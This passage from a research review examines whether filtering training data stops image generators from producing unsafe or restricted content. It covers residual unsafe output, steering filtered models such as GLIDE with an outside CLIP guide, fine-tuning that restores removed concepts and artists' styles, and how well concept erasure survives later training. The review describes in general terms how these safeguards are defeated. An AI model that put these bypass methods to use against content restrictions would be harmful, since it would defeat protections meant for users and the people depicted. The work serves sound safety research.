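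If the result holds for larger datasets, it makes the 8.4 million missed images look less alarming. A filter like that of Creţu and colleagues would delete more than a quarter of the two billion images, and the missed images would make up about 0.6 per cent of the rest. In the reduced test, an unsafe share of 0.6 per cent added just under three points to the rate of a fully filtered model. Verma and colleagues found that a few hundred images, a far smaller share of their datasets, were enough for a model to reproduce a face, but they were measuring when a model first becomes able to produce a particular person's likeness from a name. A tiny share may be enough to give a model an ability, while a larger share makes it use that ability more often. Nobody has run the controlled experiment on more than about eight million images.

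### What remains when the unsafe share is zero

A model trained on no image that LlavaGuard considered unsafe still produced unsafe images 16.6 per cent of the time (the first number in the table). Friedrich and colleagues tried several changes to find out why.

| Training set after filtering | Text encoder | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images, safe according to LlavaGuard | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
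| Generated images, safe according to all four judges | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
| Real photographs, safe according to LlavaGuard | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
| Generated images, safe according to LlavaGuard | CLIP | 14.7% |
| Generated images, safe according to LlavaGuard | Safe-CLIP | 9.6% |

One obvious possible explanation is that the filter missed some unsafe images. To test this, the researchers removed every image that any of the four judges had flagged, which was another 14.7 per cent of the data, but the rate of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6 per cent. They also argue that missed images are far too few to explain the result, because a majority of the other three judges objected to just 1 per cent of the images that LlavaGuard had passed. This is slightly overstated, since by their own measurements an unsafe share of about 1 per cent adds three or four points to the rate, which is close to the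 drop that the stricter filter achieved. Missed images may well explain part of the residual rate, but not most of it.

Chance also affects the comparison. Friedrich and colleagues trained the fully filtered model five times with different random starting points, and the five versions' average rates ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 per cent. Two later runs on other hardware gave results much closer to each other, but a difference of three points between single runs could still be partly luck. The results for real photographs and for Safe-CLIP are well outside the range of the five versions.

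Training with 1.5 million real photographs, filtered in the same way, raised the residual rate to 23.1 per cent, even though generated training images might carry over tendencies of the models that made them. Friedrich and colleagues suggest, in discussing a related result, that more realistic images are more likely to count as unsafe, and this may apply here too. Making the model three times as large did not help either, leaving the residual rate at 16.3 per cent.

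The text encoder made the largest difference. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) modified CLIP by training it further on 165,000 sets of safe and unsafe sentences and images, covering 20 kinds of content such as violence, nudity and drug use. They trained the modified model, also called Safe-CLIP, to turn an unsafe sentence into roughly the numbers that the original CLIP would produce for a cleaned-up version of the same sentence. The image generator then receives something close to a harmless request. Poppi and colleagues preferred this to training a new CLIP on filtered data because they thought cleaning data on such a scale did not yet work well.

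The fairest comparison of text encoders is between Safe-CLIP and ordinary CLIP, which have the same design. Replacing ordinary CLIP with Safe-CLIP lowered the unsafe rate by about five points, whether or not the training images were filtered. Filtering the images lowered it by about four points with ordinary CLIP. In this experiment, the choice of text encoder mattered at least as much as removing every flagged image, and using Safe-CLIP with filtered images lowered the rate more than either measure alone. A developer has to choose the encoder before training because the rest of the model learns to work with it.

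Even so, 9.6 per cent remained. Friedrich and colleagues also found a pattern in the standard encoder's output that distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones, but removing it during image generation did not lower the unsafe rate. They conclude by elimination that much of the remainder comes from the image generator's ability to combine concepts. They did not trace any particular unsafe image to the safe images that supplied its parts.

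The four classifiers that judged the images may still have made errors. They disagreed widely about the fully filtered model, rating 9.2, 9.2, 16.6 and 19.3 per cent of its images as unsafe. All four ranked the models trained on zero, 1.2 and 5 per cent unsafe images in the same order, so the effect of the training data does not depend on the choice of classifier, but the measured share of unsafe images that remains after full filtering does.

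Results from early in training give another reason to doubt the residual rate. A quarter of the way through, the fully filtered model had an unsafe rate of around 30 per cent, about twice its final value, and the models trained on small shares of unsafe images scored almost the same. A partly trained model is unlikely to depict violence or nudity better than a finished one. LlavaGuard probably mistook malformed pictures for unsafe ones, and Friedrich and colleagues report that distorted images misled it in a separate test. The low rate on ordinary prompts shows that it rarely flags harmless pictures from a finished model, but adversarial prompts may produce more distorted bodies and faces. Without human raters like those Creţu and colleagues used, it is impossible to say how much of the residual rate comes from unsafe images.

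The same prompt can produce an unsafe image on one attempt and a safe one on the next. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 of the prompts 16 times each on the fully filtered model. Of these prompts, 57 per cent never produced an unsafe image, 40 per cent produced one on some attempts, and 2 per cent produced one every time. Someone who repeats a prompt therefore has a better chance of getting an unsafe image than the average rate of 16.6 per cent suggests.

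### Why some concepts leak and others do not

The effect of filtering differed by category. The table below shows output rates for the main categories, as shares of all 10,000 images generated in each test.

| Category | Share of the original unsafe images | Output with no unsafe training images | Output with 9.6% unsafe training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
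| Violence | 14.3% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Hate and humiliation | 3.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Weapons and drugs made up the largest part of the unsafe training images but contributed little to the rise in unsafe output. Nudity, violence and sexual content accounted for about six points of the ten-point rise. A developer who ranked categories by their number of images would therefore set the wrong priorities.

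Friedrich and colleagues attribute the pattern to what a model has to learn for each kind of content. To depict nudity, a model has to learn what an unclothed body looks like, so examples matter a great deal. Humiliation depends on how the people and objects in a picture relate to each other, and a model can arrange ordinary elements in that way without any examples of humiliation. The explanation is plausible, but the figures for hate and self-harm are too small to support it firmly. Self-harm rose from 23 to 60 images out of 10,000, and both categories at least doubled.

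The distinction helps explain why some experiments find almost no leakage. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image model on about nine million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. They also trained the autoencoder from scratch and used a text encoder that had learned only from text, so no part of the model had trained on a collection of paintings. They then ran an automated search for an input that would make the model imitate Van Gogh. The same search succeeded with an early version of Stable Diffusion but failed with their model. They tested only one painter and judged the results by eye, so the evidence is only suggestive.

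Their filter also missed some art. One of the researchers looked through 10,000 of the remaining photographs and found 71 that contained some kind of art. At 0.7 per cent, that is slightly more than the share of child images left in CC3M, yet the results were very different, probably because of what the missed images showed. More than half of the 71 were photographs of sculptures, most of the others showed logos or art installations, and none was a painting. A model can't learn Van Gogh's brushwork from a photograph of a statue. The images that Creţu and colleagues failed to remove, however, all showed children, which was what they wanted the model not to learn. Developers therefore need to know how closely the missed images resemble the restricted content, as well as the filter's miss rate.

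The text encoders may also have contributed to the difference. CLIP learned from pictures and captions together, while the encoder in the photographs-only model was not trained on pictures. No experiment has swapped the two encoders while keeping everything else the same, so the effect of the encoder alone is unknown.

The effect of filtering also depends on what is being restricted. A painter's style or a particular cartoon character has details that other pictures don't supply. This fits the finding that testers couldn't prompt the version of GLIDE trained without pictures of people to produce people, or prompt a test model to produce a character invented after it was trained. It also makes the dogs-only ImageNet model a reasonable safety baseline, since a garbage truck is a definite object and every training image has a label. "Unsafe", however, is a judgment about a whole scene. A picture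 of a knife attack in a kitchen combines people, a knife and a kitchen, all of which appear in harmless photographs. Removing every violent picture leaves those parts in the training data, and violence was the largest category in the fully filtered model's unsafe output.

A child wearing glasses lies somewhere between these cases. A child is a definite subject but shares most of its visible features with adults, dolls and statues, so a model might approximate one without any examples. Creţu and colleagues could not test this by prompting because their filters always missed some children. They used the newly invented character to represent perfect filtering, but the training data contains far fewer subjects that resemble the character than subjects that resemble a child. It is unknown whether prompts would still work on a model trained without any images of children.

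## Tests of restricted image models steered by an outside model

Prompting a filtered model tests only what its own components have learned. With external guidance, someone who has the model's weights can steer it using a second model trained on unfiltered data. Few researchers have tried this on restricted image models. OpenAI ran the most informative test in 2021, on one of its own filtered models.

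### How one model steers another

Let p(x) be the probability of a picture x according to the generator. Let p(y|x) be the probability, according to a second model called the guide, that a description y fits that picture. Bayes' rule combines them into the probability of a picture given the description:

p(x|y) = p(x) · p(y|x) / p(y)

The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a quantity increases fastest as the picture changes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(y) drops out because it does not depend on the picture:

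∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x)

A diffusion model supplies the first term, because its noise estimate, rescaled and with the sign reversed, approximates that gradient. The guide supplies the second term and is the only part that has to have learned what y looks like. The program adds the two terms at each step, usually after multiplying the guide's term by a scale s to strengthen it. As Ho and Salimans explain in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), the resulting pictures come approximately from a distribution proportional to p(x) · p(y|x)^s.

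A one-dimensional example shows what this does to a restricted generator. Suppose each "picture" is a single number, the generator's output has mean 0 and variance 1, and the restricted content lies around 4. The generator's gradient is −x, and a guide that pulls towards 4 with the same basic strength has the gradient 4 − x. When the guide's gradient is multiplied by s, the two balance where −x + s(4 − x) = 0, so the guided output has mean 4s/(1 + s) and variance 1/(1 + s).

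| Guidance scale (s) | Mean of the output | Variance | Share of unguided output beyond that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.13% |
| 15 | 3.75 | 0.06 | 0.009% |

With enough guidance, the generator produces numbers close to 4, which it would almost never do alone. But it has had almost no training there, since only about one in 10,000 training examples would be above 3.75. The formula −x holds everywhere on this line, but a network that had to learn it from examples would have little basis for its estimates that far out. Bad estimates of this kind spoiled the pictures of couches with coffee tables. The output also becomes less varied as s rises. Weak guidance avoids these problems, but it moves the output only halfway, to 2, which is neither ordinary output nor restricted content.

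In theory, no guide could make a perfect generator leave its training set, because p(x) is exactly zero for any picture outside it, and multiplying zero by the guide's term still gives zero. Real networks lack this limit because they return an estimate for any input, including pictures unlike anything in their training data, and the guide's correction moves the picture whether or not that estimate is accurate.

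Most current image generators use a different technique with a confusingly similar name. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced, involves no outside model. The network estimates the noise ε twice, with the prompt and without it, and the program exaggerates the difference by a weight w:

(1 + w) · ε(x, prompt) − w · ε(x)

In *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules*, Pokle, Doucet and colleagues (2026) report that the usual guidance weight is about 7.5 and note that a constant weight can cause artifacts and over-saturated images. Both of the estimates that guidance combines come from the restricted model, so exaggerating a request cannot add outside knowledge, though it may bring out an ability that ordinary prompts miss, as it did with the small blue circles.

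External guidance also poses a practical problem because guides such as CLIP normally learn from clean images, while most denoising steps work on noisy ones. Developers can train a guide on noisy images, or have the generator estimate the finished image at each step and apply an ordinary guide to that estimate.

### The test of GLIDE (filtered)

In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) describe a text-to-image model with 3.5 billion weights. They warn that releasing it without safeguards would make convincing disinformation and deepfakes much easier to produce. OpenAI instead released GLIDE (filtered), a model with 300 million weights that it had trained on filtered data.

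The researchers started with several hundred million images from the internet and removed pictures of people, violent objects and some hate symbols. To find people, they labeled several thousand images and trained a classifier on features that CLIP extracted from them. An early version of the classifier missed some people who were poorly lit or partly hidden, and switching to a more detailed version of CLIP corrected the failures they had noticed. They tuned each filter to miss fewer than 1 per cent of the images it was meant to catch. They then checked the filters for people and for violent objects on 1,024 new images each and found no misses.

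That check was small for a dataset of this size. Finding no people in about 1,000 images is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with people in up to 0.3 per cent of the remaining data, or 300,000 images in every 100 million. The hate-symbol filter covered only the swastika and the Confederate flag, and the researchers expected other hateful symbols to remain in the data.

Adversarial prompts failed to produce recognizable people, which Nichol and colleagues took as a sign that the filter had missed few enough images of people. But the filtered model also drew unrestricted content, such as orange triangles and recycling symbols, less faithfully than an unfiltered model of the same size, probably because it had less training data. It was also much worse at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. Its failure to draw people could therefore come partly from a general weakness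 at combining concepts, which a larger filtered model might not share.

The researchers then used a public program to steer GLIDE (filtered) with a CLIP model trained on unfiltered data. The combination produced some recognizable facial expressions and some hateful imagery, though an appendix describes the people more cautiously, as "face-like objects". The faces are better evidence of CLIP's effect than the hateful imagery, because the filter had targeted only two hate symbols and the generator might have learned others from its own training data.

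As a control, the researchers ran the same program with a public diffusion model trained on ImageNet. They report roughly the same quality from both generators in the main text, but say in the appendix that the ImageNet model often produced more recognizable images. The ImageNet model had an advantage because many ImageNet photographs include people, even though few of the classes are kinds of people.

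OpenAI also trained and released a new CLIP, using filtered data, and noisy images to make it a better guide. The researchers tested it with both GLIDE (filtered) and an ImageNet model. On the prompts they tried, it did not produce significantly better violent images or images of people than existing public versions of CLIP. Because those versions could already produce some such images, the comparison shows that releasing the new guide added little to what was available, but does not show that a guide trained on filtered data is unable to produce them.

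Even without an outside model to guide it, GLIDE (filtered) could still edit supplied pictures by filling in an erased region according to a prompt. If the supplied picture shows a person, so does the result, however carefully the developer filtered the training data. Nichol and colleagues left the potential for misuse for further research. A document placed in a language model's prompt raises a similar problem.

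### Did the filter fail?

The results can be read as a failure of the filter, because a freely available component restored some of what OpenAI had removed from hundreds of millions of images. Nichol and colleagues themselves call the faces a limitation of their filtering approach. The results can also be read as evidence that the release did no additional harm, because anyone could already make equal or better images by pairing the same CLIP with the ImageNet model.

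These readings can both be true because they answer different questions. The first concerns whether filtering makes a model unable to produce something. The control is irrelevant to that question, and the faces are weak evidence against the filter. The guided images were far from convincing portraits, as we would expect from the one-dimensional example when a generator is pushed beyond its training. Pictures of people that slipped through the filter, if any did, may also have helped the model produce faces.

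The second reading, about whether OpenAI should have released the model, depends on which other tools were public in 2021, so it does not automatically apply to later releases. A modern filtered generator would draw much better than the ImageNet model did, and a guide might be more successful at steering it toward restricted content. But people can now download far better unfiltered generators, so they have less reason to steer a filtered one. The second reading would offer no reassurance about restricted content that public models cannot yet produce.

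The study also did not test the unfiltered model of the same size that OpenAI had trained, and used the ImageNet model as the control instead. Guiding both of OpenAI's small models with the same CLIP would have been the best way to measure how much of the ability the filter had removed. The researchers judged the images by eye and reported examples, not success rates, so readers cannot calculate how many attempts an adversary would need.

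### Guiding generators beyond their classes

*Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Bansal, Chu and colleagues, 2023) made it easier to steer a generator with an outside model. The method keeps the generator's weights frozen and estimates the clean image at each step, so almost any existing image-recognition model can act as the guide without being retrained on noisy images.

Bansal and colleagues used CLIP to guide a generator trained only on ImageNet. They wrote descriptions meant to fall outside the training data, naming either art styles far from realistic photography or objects that had no ImageNet class. The three images they show match the descriptions and look good. The image quality is better than in the GLIDE result, but the evidence about excluded content is weaker, because three images give no success rate and the guidance was adjusted separately for each one. An object without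 its own class may also appear in the background of photographs labeled as something else, so the generator may have been trained on images of it.

In another experiment, a face-recognition network guided Stable Diffusion to generate people who closely resembled the person in a supplied photograph. Stable Diffusion could already draw faces, and the network supplied the details of a particular face. Verma and colleagues estimated that a model needs hundreds of training pictures to learn to draw a person from their name. A guide can work from a single photograph, so removing pictures of someone from the training data gives them little protection against this method.

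Narrower generators seem harder to redirect. In the *GUIDE* demonstration with a generator limited to goldfish and tiger sharks, every picture still showed one of those fish, but with features of the unseen class, such as the oblong shape of a baguette or a snowy background. The guide also steered equally strongly towards one of the two fish, so this was not a clean test of whether the generator could produce a baguette. Still, if guidance works partly by recombining what the generator has learned, we would expect this contrast with Bansal and colleagues' results, because a generator trained on 1,000 classes has many more shapes and textures to recombine than one trained on two.

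*GOOD* (2025) uses external guidance to push a generator away from its training data and create images for training detectors of unusual inputs. These images only have to differ from the training data in a useful way. Producing a specific forbidden object is harder, so the method's success is only weak evidence that outside guidance can make a restricted model produce one.

Whether guidance has worked is hard to judge because the guiding model may give high scores to images that people would reject. Ho and Salimans compare guidance by a classifier to an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to a picture make a recognition program misidentify it. Nichol and colleagues found signs of this problem with their full, unfiltered model. By CLIP's scores, pictures made with CLIP guidance matched their captions better than those made with classifier-free guidance, but human raters disagreed. The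 ratings imply that people would choose the classifier-free picture as more realistic about 71 per cent of the time, and as a better match for the caption about 62 per cent of the time.

Strong guidance distorts images more with some generators than with others. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares networks that estimate the noise with newer ones that estimate the clean picture. A guide that needs a clean picture can use the newer network's estimate directly. With the older kind, the program has to calculate the picture from the noise estimate, which magnifies errors in that estimate. When the mixture is nine parts noise to one part picture, the error becomes nine times as large.

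Lee and Lee first tested this on artificial data that lay along two crossed lines in a 512-dimensional space. Under strong guidance, 93.3 per cent of the newer network's output stayed close to the lines, compared with 0.5 per cent of the older network's. They then guided image models towards 143 species of birds. Under strong guidance, a separate classifier recognized the intended species in 29.6 per cent of the older model's pictures and 26.0 per cent of the newer model's. But the older model repeated a few poses and dark backgrounds, while the newer one produced varied scenes. Only two of the 17 earlier papers that Lee and Lee surveyed used a measure that could detect such damage.

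All 143 species belonged to broader bird classes that the generators had trained on, so the experiment tests image quality more than the ability to produce excluded content. If the result carries over to excluded content, the poor quality that limited the guided GLIDE pictures may be less of a problem in newer generators. Larger versions of the newer model also responded better to guidance.

No published study appears to have repeated the GLIDE test on a current image model. A useful repeat would guide filtered and unfiltered versions of the same generator with the same outside model and ask people to rate the results. Pairs of models like those of Creţu and colleagues would work. Without this test, it is unclear whether a guide can make a modern filtered generator reliably produce restricted content or only fragments of it.

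The effort is easier to estimate. Guidance requires no training, so the preparation time in Creţu and colleagues' criterion is mainly trial and error during setup. Each image takes longer to generate because the program has to calculate gradients and may repeat steps. A safety-trained text encoder offers little protection when the guide processes the description with its own encoder.

### Steering away from unsafe content

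Developers can use the same mathematics as a safeguard by having y mean "this picture is safe". The second gradient then moves each unfinished picture away from unsafe content. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) points out that a generator can reliably avoid something on its own only if it associates every relevant visual feature with the words for it, which is a reason to use an outside model.

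*Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) notes that safeguards which depend on a model's own training data may handle harmful concepts badly if that data represents them poorly. Filtering makes restricted content rare in the training data, so it may weaken the generator's ability to recognize and avoid that content. A guide trained separately on unsafe examples would not have this problem.

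*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested a variation that adjusts the numbers representing the prompt instead of the picture. The tests used adversarial prompts designed to produce violent images. CLIP guided the adjustments, and GPT-4o judged the resulting images. The table gives results for the strictest of the three settings tested.

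| Image model | Judged safe without the guide | Judged safe with the guide |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 11% | 70% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 12% | 68% |
| SDXL | 4% | 77% |
| LCM | 2% | 80% |

The guide greatly reduced the share of unsafe images, but between a fifth and a third were still unsafe. On ordinary prompts, image quality changed little. In a separate test on nudity, with an early version of Stable Diffusion, the share judged safe rose from 8 per cent to between 79 and 92 per cent. That result is less convincing because the main test used the same nudity detector to steer and grade the images, so an image the detector misclassified could count as safe. Na and colleagues also report results with a different classifier to address this concern.

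A two-dimensional version of the one-dimensional example shows why the guide's scores matter. When the scores ranked samples correctly but rose too steeply, direct guidance pushed the output away from the distribution it was supposed to match. Adjusting the prompt's representation distorted the results less.

On the early Stable Diffusion model, the safeguard also raised memory use from about 8 to 45 gigabytes and the time to generate four images from 16 seconds to between 24 and 51 seconds. Using lower-precision numbers roughly halved the memory and cut the time by about a third. Research on such methods continues, for example in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026).

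*Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* acknowledges that a sufficiently skilled user could turn off its safeguard, which is also the main weakness of external filters. The paper suggests fine-tuning the generator to follow the corrected direction by itself, which would move the safeguard into the weights.

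## Experiments: fine-tuning restricted image models

Fine-tuning adds a missing concept to the generator by training it a little further on examples of what the developer left out. Anyone who has the altered model can then ask for the concept in an ordinary prompt, whereas an outside guide has to supply it again at every step of every picture.

A few examples can be enough to teach a model a new subject because it has already learned almost everything else it needs. Its original training covered how light falls on a surface, what fur and cloth look like, and how the words of a prompt relate to parts of a picture. During fine-tuning, the model's noise estimates have unusually large errors only where the new pictures differ from those in the original training data, so those differences drive much of the adjustment.

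Fine-tuning also changes the proportions of different content in the training data. Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. Two hundred pictures of one character would make up only one ten-millionth of a two-billion-image collection, but they can make up an entire fine-tuning set.

### A character newer than the model

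To test perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues needed a concept that could not have been in the training data. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. For this concept, the model is equivalent to one trained on perfectly filtered data.

Prompting never produced the character. The prompts were its name and 20 descriptions written by ChatGPT, with each description repeated five times. About a hundred failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 3 per cent, so a user might still get a picture after a hundred or more attempts.

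They then fine-tuned the denoising network on 200 pictures of the character and asked for Sprigatito wearing glasses. Of 100 images, 87 showed this. At that rate, the chance of succeeding within two attempts is above 95 per cent. Only one researcher judged the images, which is a weaker check than the panel of raters in their main study, but generous marking could not plausibly account for such a high success rate.

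The name might have helped, because "gatito" is Spanish for a small cat and the text encoder may have learned the word. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with the letters scrambled into "Gtriiaostp". The model again learned the character and could put it in a forest, but it could not reliably add glasses. Once they fine-tuned the text encoder as well, 85 of 100 images showed the character with glasses, which is too close to 87 to be a meaningful difference in a sample of this size. A meaningful name is therefore not necessary, but it did make the task easier. This is another case where a reused component supplied something that the image data lacked.

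The control doesn't rule out the possibility that related images in the original training data made fine-tuning easier. Stable Diffusion was trained on web data, which includes many cats and cartoon characters, so the model only had to learn one more example of a familiar kind. If a developer filtered out every cartoon animal, fine-tuning would have much less to build on.

Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned models whose training data they had imperfectly filtered to remove a whole category. Fine-tuning brought the number of attempts back to the unfiltered model's level on one dataset and to one attempt above it on the other. They conclude that filtering gives open-weight image models no protection.

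Altering a model is also much faster than training one, whereas their standard for open-weight models was that it should be as slow. They say the usual ways of adapting an image model take less than an hour on a small GPU. Training even the photographs-only model of Ren and colleagues took more than 11,000 GPU-hours, and they give 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Learning to paint from photographs

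Ren and colleagues tested whether a model needs to train on art before it can pick up a painter's style. They trained their model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, only on photographs. They estimate that about a third of Stable Diffusion 1.4's training images contain some kind of artwork.

They chose 17 artists with distinctive styles and collected between 9 and 50 paintings by each, 22 on average. For each artist, they trained a small add-on to the frozen model to reproduce the paintings when the prompt asked for the style and to leave the model's output unchanged when it didn't. The second aim kept the style separate from the objects in the paintings, and without it the average style score halved. A much larger add-on did worse than a small one, so the model evidently had little to learn.

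The style score comes from a program that compares a generated image with the artist's paintings. The fine-tuned photographs-only model scored 0.34, and Stable Diffusion, prompted with the artist's name, scored 0.22. The photographs-only model followed the content of the prompt slightly less closely. Ren and colleagues also showed people three paintings by an artist and asked which of two generated images matched the style better. After removing careless participants, they had 2,242 answers from 42 people. Participants chose the photographs-only model's image over the prompted Stable Diffusion's 76 per cent of the time.

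That comparison favors the fine-tuned model, which had just trained on the paintings in question. In a fairer comparison, where both models received the same add-on training, participants rated them about equally. Stable Diffusion's earlier training on millions of artworks gave it no clear advantage once both models had trained on a couple of dozen examples.

Training on art did help StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference picture during generation without changing the model's weights. It scored 0.47 with Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 with the photographs-only model, and people preferred its Stable Diffusion images to those of the fine-tuned photographs-only model about two times in three. So leaving out art did restrict the model as long as nobody changed its weights, which agrees with the failed search for a prompt that would imitate Van Gogh.

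Ren and colleagues then used a program that estimates which training images contributed most to a given output. The top five for an image in the style of Picasso were all paintings from the fine-tuning set, but the top-ranked images for outputs in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein were photographs. The estimates are approximate, but they fit the idea that most of a picture comes from the original training and fine-tuning adds what is new.

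The painter Alan Kenny let the researchers train an add-on with 11 of his works and looked at the results. He found the compositions weak but said that acquaintances would recognize the style as his, and called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time".

Art left in the training data could explain some of this. A sample of 10,000 images contained no paintings, but the full set of nine million could still contain up to about 2,700. If those were spread over many painters, there would be few examples of any one style, and Verma and colleagues estimated that a model needs more than a hundred to imitate an artist by name. The model may have learned something about paint and canvas in general from the remaining art, but it is unlikely to have learned 17 particular styles from it.

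Ren and colleagues conclude that developers could build a model without artists' work and add only the styles of artists who agree. But they also conclude that if so few pictures are enough to add a style, restricting the training data may not protect artists who refuse.

### When harmless pictures make a model less safe

The fine-tuning that brought back Sprigatito and the painting styles was meant to do so. Friedrich and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also make a filtered model less safe unintentionally. They fine-tuned all seven of their models on about 3,100 attractive pictures, a set designed to improve how a model's output looks. All four of their automatic judges had rated every picture safe.

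| Original training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe output before | Unsafe output after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| About 8 million | 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| About 8.6 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 7.8 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 4.0 |
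| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 33.1% | 9.6 |

Fine-tuning increased the unsafe output of every model. Afterwards, the cleanest model produced about as much unsafe output as a model whose original data had been 5 per cent unsafe. Filtering still made a difference, because the four models trained on about eight million images or more kept their order, although the gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 points. The full ranking of seven models did change, as the model trained on 100,000 images moved from fourth place to last.

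It is less certain that the fully filtered model's rate rises most. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, and before fine-tuning, versions of the fully filtered model had ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 per cent by chance alone. If the version they fine-tuned had started at 19.3 per cent and ended at the same rate, it would have risen by 6 points, about as much as the model trained with 1.2 per cent unsafe data. This chance variation is too small to explain the rise itself.

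The result is puzzling because a filtered model has no safeguard in its weights for fine-tuning to undo, and four judges found none of the missing material in the new pictures. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that training on attractive pictures makes the model more capable and its output more realistic, which raises the measured unsafe rate whatever those pictures show. For example, a convincing picture of a fight might be rated unsafe when a clumsy one would be rated harmless.

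Their own experiments support the part about realism better than the part about capability. Real training photographs had raised the unsafe rate, whereas tripling the model's size had not. Malformed pictures that the judge wrongly flags as unsafe could also have raised the rate, as they probably did early in training. Long fine-tuning on a few thousand pictures can distort a model's output, and when the experiment was repeated with the Safe-CLIP encoder, the distortion was bad enough to trigger false alarms. The researchers therefore cut the fine-tuning to a twentieth of its length. The unsafe rate still rose by about nine points with either encoder, from 15.8 to 24.5 per cent with the standard one and from 9.2 to 18.6 per cent with Safe-CLIP. Distortion from overlong training is thus unlikely to be the main cause, and Safe-CLIP kept most of its advantage.

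Several tests could separate these explanations. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on equal numbers of safe photographs, safe drawings and pictures drawn at random from its original training set. If realism is the cause, the photographs should raise the unsafe rate more than the drawings, and the random pictures should hardly change it. Human raters who did not know which model had made an image could judge how realistic it was and, separately, whether it showed what the prompt described. If only the realism had changed, the rise would mostly reflect how the judges respond to realistic images, rather than a change in what the model depicts. If the model had become better at following complicated prompts of every kind, including harmless ones, the safe pictures would have improved its ability to combine concepts. The second outcome is more worrying for developers, because almost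 every released model goes through some similar fine-tuning.

### Restrictions that last longer

No published study appears to have produced a filtered image model that resists fine-tuning, whereas filtered language models have withstood a good deal of it. Work on longer-lasting restrictions in image models concerns concept removal instead.

Most such removals are fragile even when the fine-tuning is unrelated to the removed concept. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports a human evaluation of edits meant to remove unsafe content from FLUX. Of 43 images that raters labeled safe after the edit, 12 moved to another category after fine-tuning.

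*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 removal methods on an early version of Stable Diffusion. The researchers fine-tuned each edited model on ordinary captioned photographs and scored how well its safety held up. Two related methods, UCE and RECE, scored 0.94 and 0.98 out of 1, while two others scored below 0.16. Image quality improved for every model, so a developer who checked only quality would have thought the update had succeeded. When the test prompts were adversarial, RECE's score fell to 0.73 and UCE's to 0.38. These scores are useful for ranking the methods but hard to translate into numbers of unsafe pictures. The published formula gives 0.5 to a model whose safety has not changed, which does not fit scores close to 1.

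Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tried to make concept removal last. They found that some attention heads, units that help relate parts of a picture to words in the prompt, barely change during ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned models from which a concept had been removed, these stable heads ended up closer to their original state than the others, so a removal that relies on altering them is easy to reverse. Their method, SHACE, leaves 30 of the most stable heads untouched and makes its changes elsewhere.

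Researchers removed guns from an image model using either a widely used older method or SHACE, then fine-tuned the model on four pictures of a dog. On the simplest test, fine-tuning raised the share of cases in which guns appeared from 2 to 24 per cent with the older method and from 0 to 6 per cent with SHACE. Under one kind of adversarial prompt, the share rose from 20 to 51 per cent with the older method and from 10 to 16 per cent with SHACE.

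The choice of heads may matter less than the theory implies. When Li and colleagues protected 30 random heads, the simplest test gave 4 per cent after fine-tuning, slightly better than SHACE. The adversarial figure was much worse, at 42 per cent, but it was already 34 per cent before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore added 8 points, compared with 6 for SHACE and 40 with no heads protected. Protecting some heads clearly helped the removal survive fine-tuning, and choosing the stable ones mainly made the initial removal more thorough.

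Fine-tuning on a dog is also an easy test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor any similar method offers a general guarantee against fine-tuning on the removed concept itself, as Creţu and colleagues did with Sprigatito. *GIFT* (2025) addresses that harder case with what it calls immunization, which prepares a model in advance to learn certain concepts badly. It reports that an immunized model was significantly worse at relearning objects and art styles but could still generate a wide range of safe concepts.

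Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that immunization, which builds a model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning, often requires training on the task it is meant to obstruct, and that for some restricted content the law does not let developers hold the data. They also find few defenses against lighter forms of fine-tuning, which change only a small part of a model. Composite concepts are even harder to defend against, because the defense would have to block training on two subjects together while allowing training on either one alone, and researchers have barely begun to study how to do that.

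## Experiments: language models trained on filtered text

After a short period of fine-tuning, a filtered image model can generate the kind of content that was removed from its training data. Some filtered language models have needed much more fine-tuning to recover what was removed, which is the best evidence that data filtering can protect an open-weight model. Others have recovered it almost at once. The outcome depends on what the researchers removed and how they judged whether it had come back.

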